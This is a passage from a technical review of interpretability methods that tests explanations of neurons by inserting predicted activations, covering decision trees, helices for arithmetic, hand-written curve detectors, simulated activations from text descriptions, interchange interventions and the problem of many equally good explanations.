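Kantamneni and Tegmark do not know how the neurons combine the two helices. They suspect the neurons use the trigonometric identities in the Clock algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, but they could not isolate this step. They call the algorithm a Clock mainly because a helix for a + b appears. The Pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b, but their strength depends on a − b, and the neuron formula has no term that could represent this dependence. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods at work. The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, because the helix for a + b had less effect on its answers. They suggest that its more complex neurons use a modified algorithm.

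GPT-J's mistakes fit the helix. Its wrong numerical answers are 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Two numbers that differ by 10 have the same angle on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and are only 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 100. If an answer's score is the sum, over the four circles, of the cosine of its angle from the correct answer, an answer off by 10 scores 3.81 out of 4 and an answer off by 1 scores 1.12. But a model that worked out the last digit separately from the tens could make the same mistakes without a helix.

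Such a model would be closer to a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues (2024), which Kantamneni and Tegmark discuss. In that account, language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in particular neurons rather than a single algorithm. The two accounts may overlap for a single neuron. If a neuron's input follows a wave of period 10 in a + b, it is highest for sums with certain last digits, so one could also describe it as a last-digit heuristic. A replacement test could compare the two accounts by inserting a smooth wave in one run and a fixed value for each last digit in another, with the same number of coefficients.

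More recent work suggests that individual neurons are a reasonable unit for studying other tasks in language models. Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, because they expected these directions to be easier to interpret than neurons. In 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of these directions. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons handled steps such as getting from the city to the state.

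Arora and colleagues changed the model's output by steering these neurons, which means pushing their activations in a chosen direction. Steering shows that the neurons influence the answer, but it does not require predicting their activations on each input. A stricter test of the claim about states would replace the activations for each city with their average over other cities in the same state. If the neurons encode only the state, the answers should not change.

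### Curve detectors written by hand

The oldest of these cases comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) examines ten neurons in layer 3b that each respond most strongly to curves of a different orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes how the network builds these neurons from detectors for lines and simpler curves, and reports that the team rebuilt the curve detectors by setting every weight by hand.

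They set the weights from their understanding of the algorithm, without fitting them to the neurons' activations. According to Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the artificial network has hundreds of neurons in five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the ten detectors are nearly rotated copies of one another, so a much shorter description covers them all. The artificial network starts from the image, so it isn't given the answer. In this respect it is closer to the idealised weights of Wu and colleagues than to the trees or the helix.

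*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the artificial neurons with the natural ones on computer-drawn curves. The artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" over a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues write that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the originals.

Two sources describe putting the artificial neurons into InceptionV1. Neel Nanda, who led the study of addition modulo 113, writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, that the researchers inserted the hand-coded neurons and mostly recovered the original performance. He also warns that image models are not his field and that the post may contain errors. Olah, a co-author of the curve studies, says in the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that one can replace part of a network with hand-written weights that imitate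 it. Neither source gives the accuracy before and after the swap, so both are much weaker evidence than a measured result.

Similar responses to drawn curves cannot replace such a result, partly because drawn curves are unusual inputs. Some of them activated the natural neurons by as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The neuron that Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely fires on only 11% of photographs, and usually weakly. They estimated, from over 800 images that one of them labelled by hand, that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total output. They attribute the rest to labelling errors, including curves too subtle to notice, and to noisy images. An artificial neuron could match the natural one on every clear curve and still differ on much of this remainder.

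A comparison that varies only radius and orientation also can't show differences in how the neurons handle colour, brightness and texture. The natural neurons respond in largely the same way regardless of all three. One of Nanda's open problems is to hand-code curve detectors that include colour.

Similarity between responses also doesn't show which differences matter for later layers. A single rare mistake by a surrogate for the parity neurons could do great damage, whereas the network that adds modulo 113 improved when most of a typical neuron's variance was removed.

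Even a successful swap of the ten neurons would need an ablation for comparison, because the rest of the network would still have some information about curves and the classifier might do well for that reason. The ten neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations, and *Curve Detectors* suggests that neurons with two preferred orientations help to fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors in these gaps that were not apparent from individual neurons.

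### Fitted coefficients and dependence on the neurons

The three cases differ in how much the researchers fitted and in how they chose the neurons:

| | OthelloGPT | GPT-J | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen for | good fit to a tree | estimated effect on the answer | response to curves |
| Fitted for each neuron | up to 15 questions and 16 values | 27 coefficients | nothing |
| Other neurons during the test | left in place, except those with trees in the same layers | set to their means | no test with published figures |
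| Does the behaviour depend on the neurons? | yes, ablation lowers accuracy | yes, by selection | comparing responses cannot show this |

In total, the trees for the 913 neurons in layer 5 contain up to 14,608 values, and the formulas for GPT-J have 123,849 coefficients. Overfitting is still a limited concern, because each neuron's small set of coefficients must fit thousands of inputs. The bigger problem is that the fit adapts to whatever the neuron does, so it fails only if no tree or wave of that size can match the neuron.

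Choosing neurons by fit also risks selecting ones that are unimportant to the model. In OthelloGPT, only the ablations showed that the neurons trees describe best do matter. Choosing neurons by effect, as with GPT-J, risks selecting ones that fit the formula badly, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that more influential neurons tended to fit it better.

OthelloGPT's high accuracy and GPT-J's 75% are not comparable because the two tests treated the remaining neurons differently. In OthelloGPT, the 1,135 neurons in layer 5 that the trees did not fit well kept their real activations, which could make up for errors in the inserted values. In GPT-J, the remaining neurons were fixed at their means, so they could not compensate. Running each test both ways would show how much the remaining neurons' real activations contribute to accuracy.

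For the curve detectors, the choice of behaviour matters as much as the choice of neurons. Ten neurons may have little effect on accuracy over all images, so swapping in artificial versions would seem to succeed however poor they were. A better target is a behaviour that fails without the neurons being tested. When Olah's team removed a neuron that detects animals' heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right. A comparable test for curves would take images that InceptionV1 gets wrong without its curve neurons and count how many it gets right with the hand-written ones.

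## Predicted values taken from written descriptions

Decision trees, helices and hand-set weights all let researchers calculate a neuron's value directly. For most neurons in a language model, researchers have no formula and at best a short description such as "fires on years". They can still get predicted values by giving another language model the description and a text, and having it estimate how strongly the neuron should fire on each word.

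### From a sentence to a number

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this method to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave GPT-4 the excerpts on which a neuron fired most strongly, with its activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and had it write a short description of the neuron. They then used GPT-4 as a simulator, which estimated the neuron's activation on each token of a new text, given only the description and the text.

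The simulator's estimate is a rating on a short scale, such as 0 to 9. A researcher can average the ratings, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each, because using only the most likely rating would discard information. Suppose the description is "years" and the token is "1500" in a sentence about 1500 people. If the simulator gives 0 a probability of 0.90, 1 a probability of 0.06 and 9 a probability of 0.04, the estimate is 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42. This method requires access to the simulator's probabilities, which can limit the choice of simulator. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version in which GPT-4 writes the descriptions but the weaker GPT-3.5 acts as the simulator, because OpenAI's public interface returned probabilities only for GPT-3.5.

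An estimate of 0.42 still has to be converted to the neuron's own scale. Bills and colleagues multiplied their estimates by one constant and added another, both based on the neuron's real activations. The converted estimate serves as the predicted value in a replacement test.

### Scores for GPT-2's neurons

Bills and colleagues scored such insertions with a version of the normalised score that replaces the change in loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence) between the original and altered outputs. But insertion takes a lot of computation. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation between simulated and real activations instead, after finding it a reasonable proxy.

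Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random excerpts and those that activate the neuron most. Even on this mixture, the average score in layer 10 was only 0.147. Their team at OpenAI released descriptions for all 307,200 neurons, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly, although over 1,000 reached 0.8. Oikarinen and Weng reported that most descriptions scored very close to 0 with insertion on random text.

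### Checking the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they collected sentences containing words that fit the description and sentences containing words on which the neuron fired. The neuron fired on 64% of the words that fit (the precision), and 50% of the words on which it fired fit the description (the recall). A neuron described as responding to four-digit years fired on "1959" but not "2003", and one described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday".

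The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Randomly paired neurons and descriptions scored 0, so the descriptions contain information about the neurons. But among these 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. The original score therefore didn't indicate which descriptions were more accurate.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect behaviour that involves the described concept. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". If neurons described as responding to locations encode the country, then giving them the values they have in the same sentence about France should change the answer to "Paris". They ran such tests on numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. In each test, they ranked neurons by the score of the relevant description and changed a growing share of them.

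On most tasks, neurons chosen this way had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. On numbers, they did better than random neurons but far worse than neurons whose activations correlated with the target words. Simulation errors can't explain this result, because the inserted values came from the network itself. The descriptions had failed to pick out the neurons that mattered. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way, so even an accurate description of one neuron might explain little of the model's behaviour.

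### From correlation to insertion

In image models, Oikarinen and Weng compared their weighted sums of concepts with short descriptions from three earlier methods. They inserted the simulated values into ResNet-50, one neuron at a time, and averaged the scores:

| Source of the description | Correlation | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.0137 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.0165 |
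| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.0215 |
| Weighted sum, concepts from image labels | 0.292 | 0.0433 |
| Weighted sum, concepts from an image model | 0.377 | 0.0727 |

A rough calculation shows why the insertion scores are so much lower than the correlations. If a prediction has a correlation of ρ with the real activation and the best possible scale, its typical error is √(1 − ρ²) times the error of always predicting the mean. Changing one neuron usually changes the loss only slightly, and roughly in proportion to the error, so the score should be about 1 − √(1 − ρ²). For a correlation of 0.377 this gives 0.074, close to the measured 0.0727. (The formula gives figures that are too low for the weakest methods, partly because correlations vary between neurons.)

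The same formula gives an insertion score of only 0.4 for a correlation of 0.8. The divergence that Bills and colleagues used grows with the square of the error when the error is small, so their score should be closer to ρ². That is 0.64 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.02 for the layer 10 average of 0.147.

### Rewriting one layer of Pythia

Inserting simulated values into one neuron leaves the rest of the network intact. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to replace the whole sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters.

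Many neurons fire in several unrelated contexts, which makes them hard to describe in a sentence. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained a transcoder, a wide, sparse network that learns to reproduce the combined output of the layer's neurons from the same input. It has 32,768 units, but on each token only the 32 with the highest values stay active, and the rest are set to 0. The output is a weighted sum of the active units, plus a constant and a direct linear connection from the input. Because so few units are active at once, each should have a narrower role than an ordinary neuron.

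The test then worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each unit from contexts in which it was active. This step used a pipeline that Paulo and others had described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).
2. Llama 3 8B, the simulator, read each description with a passage of text and rated how well the last token matched it, from 0 to 9. Paulo and Belrose instructed it that most tokens should have no relation to the description.
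3. They averaged the ratings, weighted by probability, and converted the result to the unit's own scale.
4. They kept the 32 highest values and passed them through the transcoder's original output weights.
5. They ran the rest of Pythia and measured its loss on the next token.

With 32,768 units and 10,000 prompts, this took about 328 million ratings. Pythia's original loss on these prompts was 3.19. Paulo and Belrose compared the altered model with earlier versions of Pythia, saved partway through training:

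| Replacement for the layer's neurons | Loss comparable to |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | Pythia after 25% of its training data |
| Transcoder with simulated activations | Pythia after 10–15% |
| Zero output | about the same as with simulated activations |
| Transcoder with simulated activations, uncalibrated | Pythia after almost no training |

The percentages are approximate because Pythia's loss on these prompts did not fall steadily during training. The first row shows that the transcoder alone worsens the model's performance considerably, even without any descriptions. The simulated activations worsen it further, to about the level expected if the layer's neurons had contributed nothing.

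Paulo and Belrose also replaced only some of the units and left the others with their real activations. Replacing randomly chosen units did more damage than zeroing, and also more than replacing the units that had the best descriptions. They got similar results on 1,000 prompts with a sparse autoencoder on the activations that the same layer passes on.

In their comparison with zeroing, Paulo and Belrose describe the baseline both as a zero output and as a prediction that every unit is inactive. These differ in their transcoder, because the constant and the direct connection would still contribute to the output if every unit were inactive. The paper reports the median absolute change in loss because a few prompts produced very large changes. The median shows the effect on a typical prompt but would hide rare, severe failures.

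### Why the ratings need calibration

Llama's raw ratings were far too high. Only 32 of the 32,768 transcoder units are active on each token, so the average unit is exactly 0 on all but one token in 1,024. A probability-weighted average of ratings is almost never exactly 0, because a language model gives every rating at least a tiny probability. Paulo and Belrose found that the simulator predicted high activations several orders of magnitude too often.

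Quantile normalisation corrected the distribution of a unit's ratings by replacing them with its real activation values in the same order. If a unit is active on 0.1% of tokens, its highest 0.1% of ratings receive its real activation values, with the strongest going to the highest rating, and all its other ratings become 0. These values can still be on the wrong tokens. If a unit fires once in 1,000 tokens and its highest rating is on a different token, the normalised ratings contain one false alarm and one miss.

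The distribution is hard to estimate for units that are active so rarely. Paulo and Belrose measured the real activations on 10 million tokens but could afford ratings on only 10,000 prompts, in which the average unit is active about ten times. The loss was much higher with 1,000 prompts, in which the average unit is active about once. The simulated values did better than zeroing when they instead used the distribution of the real activations on the prompts being tested. They expect that 100,000 ratings per unit would give a similar improvement, but they did not check because of the cost.

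Calibration adds information about how often and how strongly the unit fires, which the description lacks. Using the distribution from the test prompts adds even more, because it determines how many times each unit will be active during the test. An improvement due to this added information is not evidence that the descriptions are better than they seemed.

### The arithmetic of false positives

Paulo and Belrose attribute the poor results mainly to low specificity, which is the share of inactive units that the simulator correctly identifies as inactive. If only 32 of 32,768 units should be active, even a simulator with 99% specificity would wrongly switch on about 327 others, or about ten false positives for every unit that should be active.

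Keeping only the 32 highest values does not solve the problem, because the correct units still have to rank above the false positives. If the simulator switched on all 32 correct units and 328 wrong ones, and ranked them in random order, only about three of the 32 units kept would be correct. The descriptions' actual specificity before calibration was about 80%, which means the simulator switches on over 6,500 wrong units per token.

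A description can have this problem and still score well, because scores usually come from selected examples. The pipeline that Paulo and Belrose used to rank descriptions tested each one on 100 examples where the unit was active and 100 where it was inactive. The table assumes that the simulator recognises 80% of active cases, and shows what share of its positive predictions are then correct:

| Specificity | Correct, half of examples active | Correct, one in 1,024 active | Units wrongly on per token |
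|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.4% | 6,547 |
| 99% | 98.8% | 7.3% | 327 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 43.9% | 33 |

A score on balanced examples barely changes when specificity rises from 99% to 99.9%, but across a whole layer that rise cuts false positives from 327 to 33. Such scores are still useful for ranking descriptions, since Paulo and Belrose found that higher-scoring descriptions had higher specificity and missed fewer active cases.

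Huang and colleagues give an example of a description that could get a perfect score despite being wrong half the time. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The excerpts that activate it most contain "2000", so the mistake can appear only in the five random excerpts used for scoring. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%. A test designed around the description would include "2001" and expose the error.

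### Wrong, vague or badly simulated

A failed replacement doesn't show which part of the process failed. The description may be wrong, as with the neuron that fires on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". It may also be too vague to give a definite prediction. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions from Bills and colleagues contain the vague phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better for writing descriptions, because each one would have a definite meaning.

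The simulator can also misread an accurate description. Bills and colleagues found that larger simulators did better but still fell short of people. A researcher could look for such errors by giving the same description to several simulators and to people. If they all predict that a unit will fire and it doesn't, the description is probably wrong. If their predictions differ, either the description is vague or some of them misread it.

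In the Pythia experiment, the calibration method may also have contributed. If a unit's simulated values have the same mean and variance, σ², as its real activations, and a correlation of ρ with them, their mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Always inserting the mean gives an error of σ², so the simulated values are better only if ρ is above 0.5. Fitting a scale and a constant by least squares would instead shrink uncertain predictions towards the mean and give an error of σ²(1 − ρ²), which is never above σ². With a correlation of 0.45, for instance, the error is 10% larger than that of inserting the mean if the distribution is matched, and about 20% smaller if the scale and constant are fitted.

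For a unit that is active so rarely, inserting 0 is almost the same as inserting the mean. The calculation ignores interactions between units and the effect of errors on later layers, but it shows that informative descriptions can still do no better than zeroing. The result is strong evidence that these descriptions, with this simulator and calibration, cannot replace the layer, but weaker evidence about how well they would do with a different conversion from ratings to activations.

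### Better descriptions since 2025

OpenAI reported that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions using the neuron's activations on them. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar units, so that it has to describe how they differ. Both approaches would address false positives directly.

Another approach is to train a model to write the descriptions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama-3.1-8B. On 1,550 directions left out of training, activations simulated from descriptions written by a trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B had an average correlation of about 0.45 with the real activations, compared with 0.43 for the existing descriptions it was trained on. Descriptions from a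 trained version of Qwen3-8B, a different model of similar size, reached 0.41, which suggests that a model has some advantage in describing its own activations. However, the improvement over the existing descriptions is small, and Li and colleagues measured correlation rather than the effect of inserting the simulated values.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe all of a layer's activations at one token together, instead of one unit across many texts. One language model, the verbaliser, turns the activations into a few short passages of English, and another, the reconstructor, turns the English back into activations. Training rewards the verbaliser for text from which the reconstructor can recover the original activations. In three Claude models, the reconstructed activations explained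 60% to 80% of the variance, compared with 30% to 40% before the two models were trained together. A replication on a Qwen model, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, reached 70%.

These figures are far better than any from descriptions of single units, but they measure something different. The verbaliser has access to the activations it describes, whereas the simulator in the Pythia experiment had to predict them from the text. High variance explained shows that a few hundred words can hold much of the information in the activations, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted them.

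Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited the descriptions and inserted activations reconstructed from the edited text. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse. In Claude Haiku 3.5, replacing the original activations with the reconstructed ones consistently produced "mouse". In Claude Opus 4.6, the same replacement had no effect, but adding the difference between the edited and original reconstructions changed the rhyme about half the time. The descriptions therefore capture something that influences the output in both models.

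The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a source that does not appear in the passage. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate reconstruction does not make a description true. If the reconstructor has learned that a certain false sentence usually accompanies activations about Korean history, the sentence will help it recover those activations. Another critic, in the post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, considers most of the text confabulated under the original reward.

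Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much the content of the descriptions matters by deleting individual statements. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which statements were true. Translating the descriptions into French reduced accuracy only slightly, which is evidence that the exact wording does not carry a private code. This result does not rule out the problem that Šekrst and Geld raise, because a false sentence remains false in French and can still identify the same activations.

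## Which rival explanations a replacement test can exclude

A reconstructor can produce the right activations from a false sentence, and the entries of ρ(ab) can replace the values of neurons even if those neurons never multiplied matrices. The rest of the network still works with the inserted values in both cases, so scoring only its answers doesn't show which explanation is right. An experiment can exclude a rival explanation only if it produces a result that the rival doesn't predict.

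Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction gives such experiments a general form. A change inside the network should have the same effect as the matching change in the algorithm.

### Values for another input

An interchange intervention tests whether neurons compute the quantity attributed to them, using two inputs called the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on the base, but replaces the activations of some neurons with the ones they have on the source. To predict the network's answer, the researcher runs the proposed algorithm on the base with the matching variable set to its value on the source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions in which the network's answer matches the prediction.

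Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one does. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. The base input is triangle–triangle and triangle–square, and the source input is square–triangle and triangle–triangle. Exactly one pair matches in each, so the answer to both is "false". If the neurons for the first pair take their activations from the source while the network runs on the base, the later layers receive a mismatch for both pairs, and the answer should change to "true", which neither input gives by itself.

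If the base and the source are the same input, the intervention changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy. A replacement test is close to this case. It sets neurons to the values a theory predicts for the current input, and the expected answer is the one the network already gives. The test can fail if the theory predicts the wrong values, but neurons that have no effect on the answer pass with any values.

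The same neurons would score only 56% under interchange. With three shapes, a random pair matches one third of the time, so the first pairs of two random inputs either both match or both don't in 5/9 of cases (1/9 + 4/9). In the other 4/9, the answer should change but doesn't. A group of neurons that held the network's final answer would also score 56%, because it would pass on the source's answer instead of the combined one. A useless group can therefore score well above zero.

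An interchange is uninformative if it swaps everything the readout receives. Giving the permutation network's readout all 128 activations from another input makes it output that input's answer, however the neurons computed it. Swapping only the seven sign neurons is a real test. If the readout adds the two traces with the weights estimated earlier, reversing the sign should leave the right answer ahead but cut its probability from nearly 100% to about 83%, with most of the rest going to the ten answers that are one swap away. (This ignores noise.)

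Inserting values from other inputs can also expose neurons that the model needs but whose activations barely change between inputs. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked the language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect either. These activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12 between questions. The model needs them, but they do not seem to carry information about any particular city, even though the zeroing result would usually count as good evidence that the neurons help to find the capital. A replacement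 test that inserted one constant per neuron would have succeeded.

### Finding a variable by training a map

A variable in an algorithm rarely corresponds to a neat group of neurons, so researchers often train a map that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. They then swap some of the coordinates between inputs and translate back. The map is trained so that the network's answers match the algorithm's.

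The result depends on how flexible the map is. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to every algorithm for it. The proof needs a few assumptions, chiefly that no layer loses information about the input and that each layer can be set to produce any output.

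They then trained such maps on a small network that solves a version of the matching task. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but with nonlinear maps it fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The linear result alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence about where the network does the computation. The most flexible maps reached over 80% even on networks with random, untrained weights.

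The result was more extreme in language models, which were tested on the task Li and Janson used, naming the person who receives an object. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained Pythia models of every size tested. They also matched the algorithm to trained models that were too small to learn the task.

Sutter and colleagues note that the map in their proof amounts to extreme overfitting, and that the theorem does not guarantee that the map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. But their experiments tested the maps on new examples, so overfitting to the training examples can't fully explain their results. Restricting the map to linear functions removes the problem only by assuming that the network stores its variables linearly.

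Replacement tests have the same weakness at the step that converts the predicted quantity into activations. A large trained network doing this conversion could learn to insert whatever makes the readout give the right answer. A conversion that fits only a scale and a constant has little capacity to do this.

Repeating the whole analysis on an untrained network is a useful check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends it and takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Twenty randomised copies of the network are enough for a test at the 5% level, since a result stronger than all twenty has a p-value of 1/21.

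### Many perfect explanations of one network

Even without flexible maps, several explanations can pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows this in networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to check every candidate explanation. One function was XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The same problem applies to the parity neurons, because the parity attributed to them is odd when exactly one of a and b is odd.

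A search of one XOR network found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations that assigned logical operations to its neurons, which makes over 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation. A second search, which started from algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out, found 159 mappings that were also perfect.

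Several interpretations can fit the same computation. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1. If an activation of 1 or more counts as true, the neuron computes "or", and if only 2 counts, it computes "and". XOR can likewise be interpreted as "one or the other, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". More data would not help choose between them, because XOR has only four possible input combinations.

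Two studies from 2026 suggest that coincidence is no less likely in real networks than in toy ones, even though real networks are larger. Neither study could check every explanation the way Méloux and colleagues did.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices researchers make when searching for a circuit, such as the type of ablation and the measure of success, using only options from published software. The model was GPT-2 small and the task was again to name the recipient. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most to the task and how widely the contributions are spread. Of the 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit, and 73% of pairs of these circuits led to different statements. The most common statement was that early layers contribute most, followed by the statement that late layers do.

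Mahale found little sign that the circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism, which would have made the disagreement harmless. Their behaviour agreed hardly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.015, where 1 is complete agreement). However, the circuits did not all pass one common test. Searches that use different measures of success partly test different things, and fixing the measure lowered the disagreement to 59%. With circuit size held fixed, statements from real circuits also disagreed less often than those from random ones (27% against 42%). The study is better evidence that conclusions depend on the method than that thousands of explanations are equally good.

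Yavuz applied the same test to different sets of neurons. The questions required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to his enemy, Scar. In three language models, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to the activations they have when the question asks only for the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, Simba, to the final one. Random groups of 12 never had this effect. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each selected group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preference.

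These neurons hold more than the constant signal in the capital questions, but how much more is uncertain. Substituting activations from an unrelated question also weakened the preference for the right answer, typically by 85% to 92% of its original size. Part of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the answer rather than from supplying "Simba".

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

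Méloux and colleagues leave this question open because the answer depends on what the explanation is for. Any explanation that allows reliable prediction or control of a network is enough for those purposes, but understanding the network may require stricter criteria that leave fewer candidates.

In an "interpretability illusion", an intervention changes the output through a pathway the network does not normally use. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov et al.'s definition. For controlling a network's output, it matters little which side is right, as long as the intervention works.

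*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives another reason not to insist on one explanation. Mechanisms in biology and neuroscience rarely have a single correct level of description, and different ways of dividing a network may suit different aims, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes the more ambitious claim that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that this view makes uniqueness more important, since nobody can claim to have found the true algorithm while the evidence fits several. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out only some of them, because many incompatible circuits are both faithful and minimal.

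Some of this multiplicity is harmless for claims about what neurons compute. A researcher can accept both the entries of ρ(ab) and the coset memberships as descriptions of what the neurons hold, and needs to choose between them only when making claims about how the neurons produce those values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions when several mechanisms could each produce the behaviour, and a narrower class of candidates when the data fit too many formulas.

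### Replacements without a meaning

Low loss after a replacement can be easy to achieve, because activations often carry overlapping information. The activations of the four types of parity neuron described at the start always add up to 2, so a researcher can replace any one of them with 2 minus the sum of the other three. This leaves the loss unchanged on every input, although the formula does not involve permutations or parity.

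Engineers use such formulas to make networks smaller. Asiaee's pruning method replaces the removed units with constants or weighted sums of the remaining units, and it works without any claim about what the units mean. Asiaee writes that the remaining variables "may support interpretation" but guarantees only the network's behaviour.

One experiment removed up to three quarters of the hidden units in the last block of DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier with an accuracy of 84.6%. Without retraining, accuracy stayed at 83.2% or higher with four of the six methods for selecting units, including random choice, but fell below 5% with the method that used weighted sums. After further training, accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of the original with all six methods, and the best single result came from random selection. Accuracy after retraining is therefore no evidence that the values inserted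 in a replacement test were right.

Interchange interventions were harder to pass. In a different image classifier, one layer was reduced to half its units. The reduced classifier agreed with the original on 67.5% of interventions when Asiaee's best method was used, compared with 53.8% for random selection.

A readout that uses few directions also makes low loss easy to achieve. In the network that adds modulo 113, the readout depends almost entirely on ten directions in the 512-dimensional space of neuron activations. On average, only 10/512, or about 2%, of a random change's squared size lies in those directions. An inserted formula could therefore be badly wrong about the neurons and still hardly affect the answer, if its errors were in other directions. Adding random changes as large as those errors to the activations shows how much of the low loss comes from this insensitivity.

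### Inputs outside the test

Two explanations can also agree on every input a researcher tries and disagree on others. Suppose someone tests the two-neuron parity network only on pairs in which a is even. The sign of ab then equals the sign of b, so the claim that these neurons compute the parity of b passes with a loss of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. When a is odd, the replacement based on that claim always has the wrong parity, and the loss is about 10. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out more generally that explanations that fit equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data.

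For permutations and modular addition, researchers can avoid the problem by running every input, but nobody can do this for a language model. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers from 0 to 99 gives 107 the same angle as 7 on all four circles, because the circles' periods (2, 5, 10 and 100) all divide 100. Only the straight line separates the two numbers, so sums with three-digit numbers would test the formula harder than more sums of numbers below 100.

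Rephrasing a question is usually a less demanding test than changing its subject. The groups of neurons that Yavuz selected for one two-step question also worked when that question was rephrased, but had much weaker effects on other two-step questions. Testing only rephrasings would have made the result look more general than it was.

### How sure a measured score is

When researchers can't run every input, they estimate a score from a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that such a score means little unless researchers report which inputs and interventions it averages over and how uncertain the average is.

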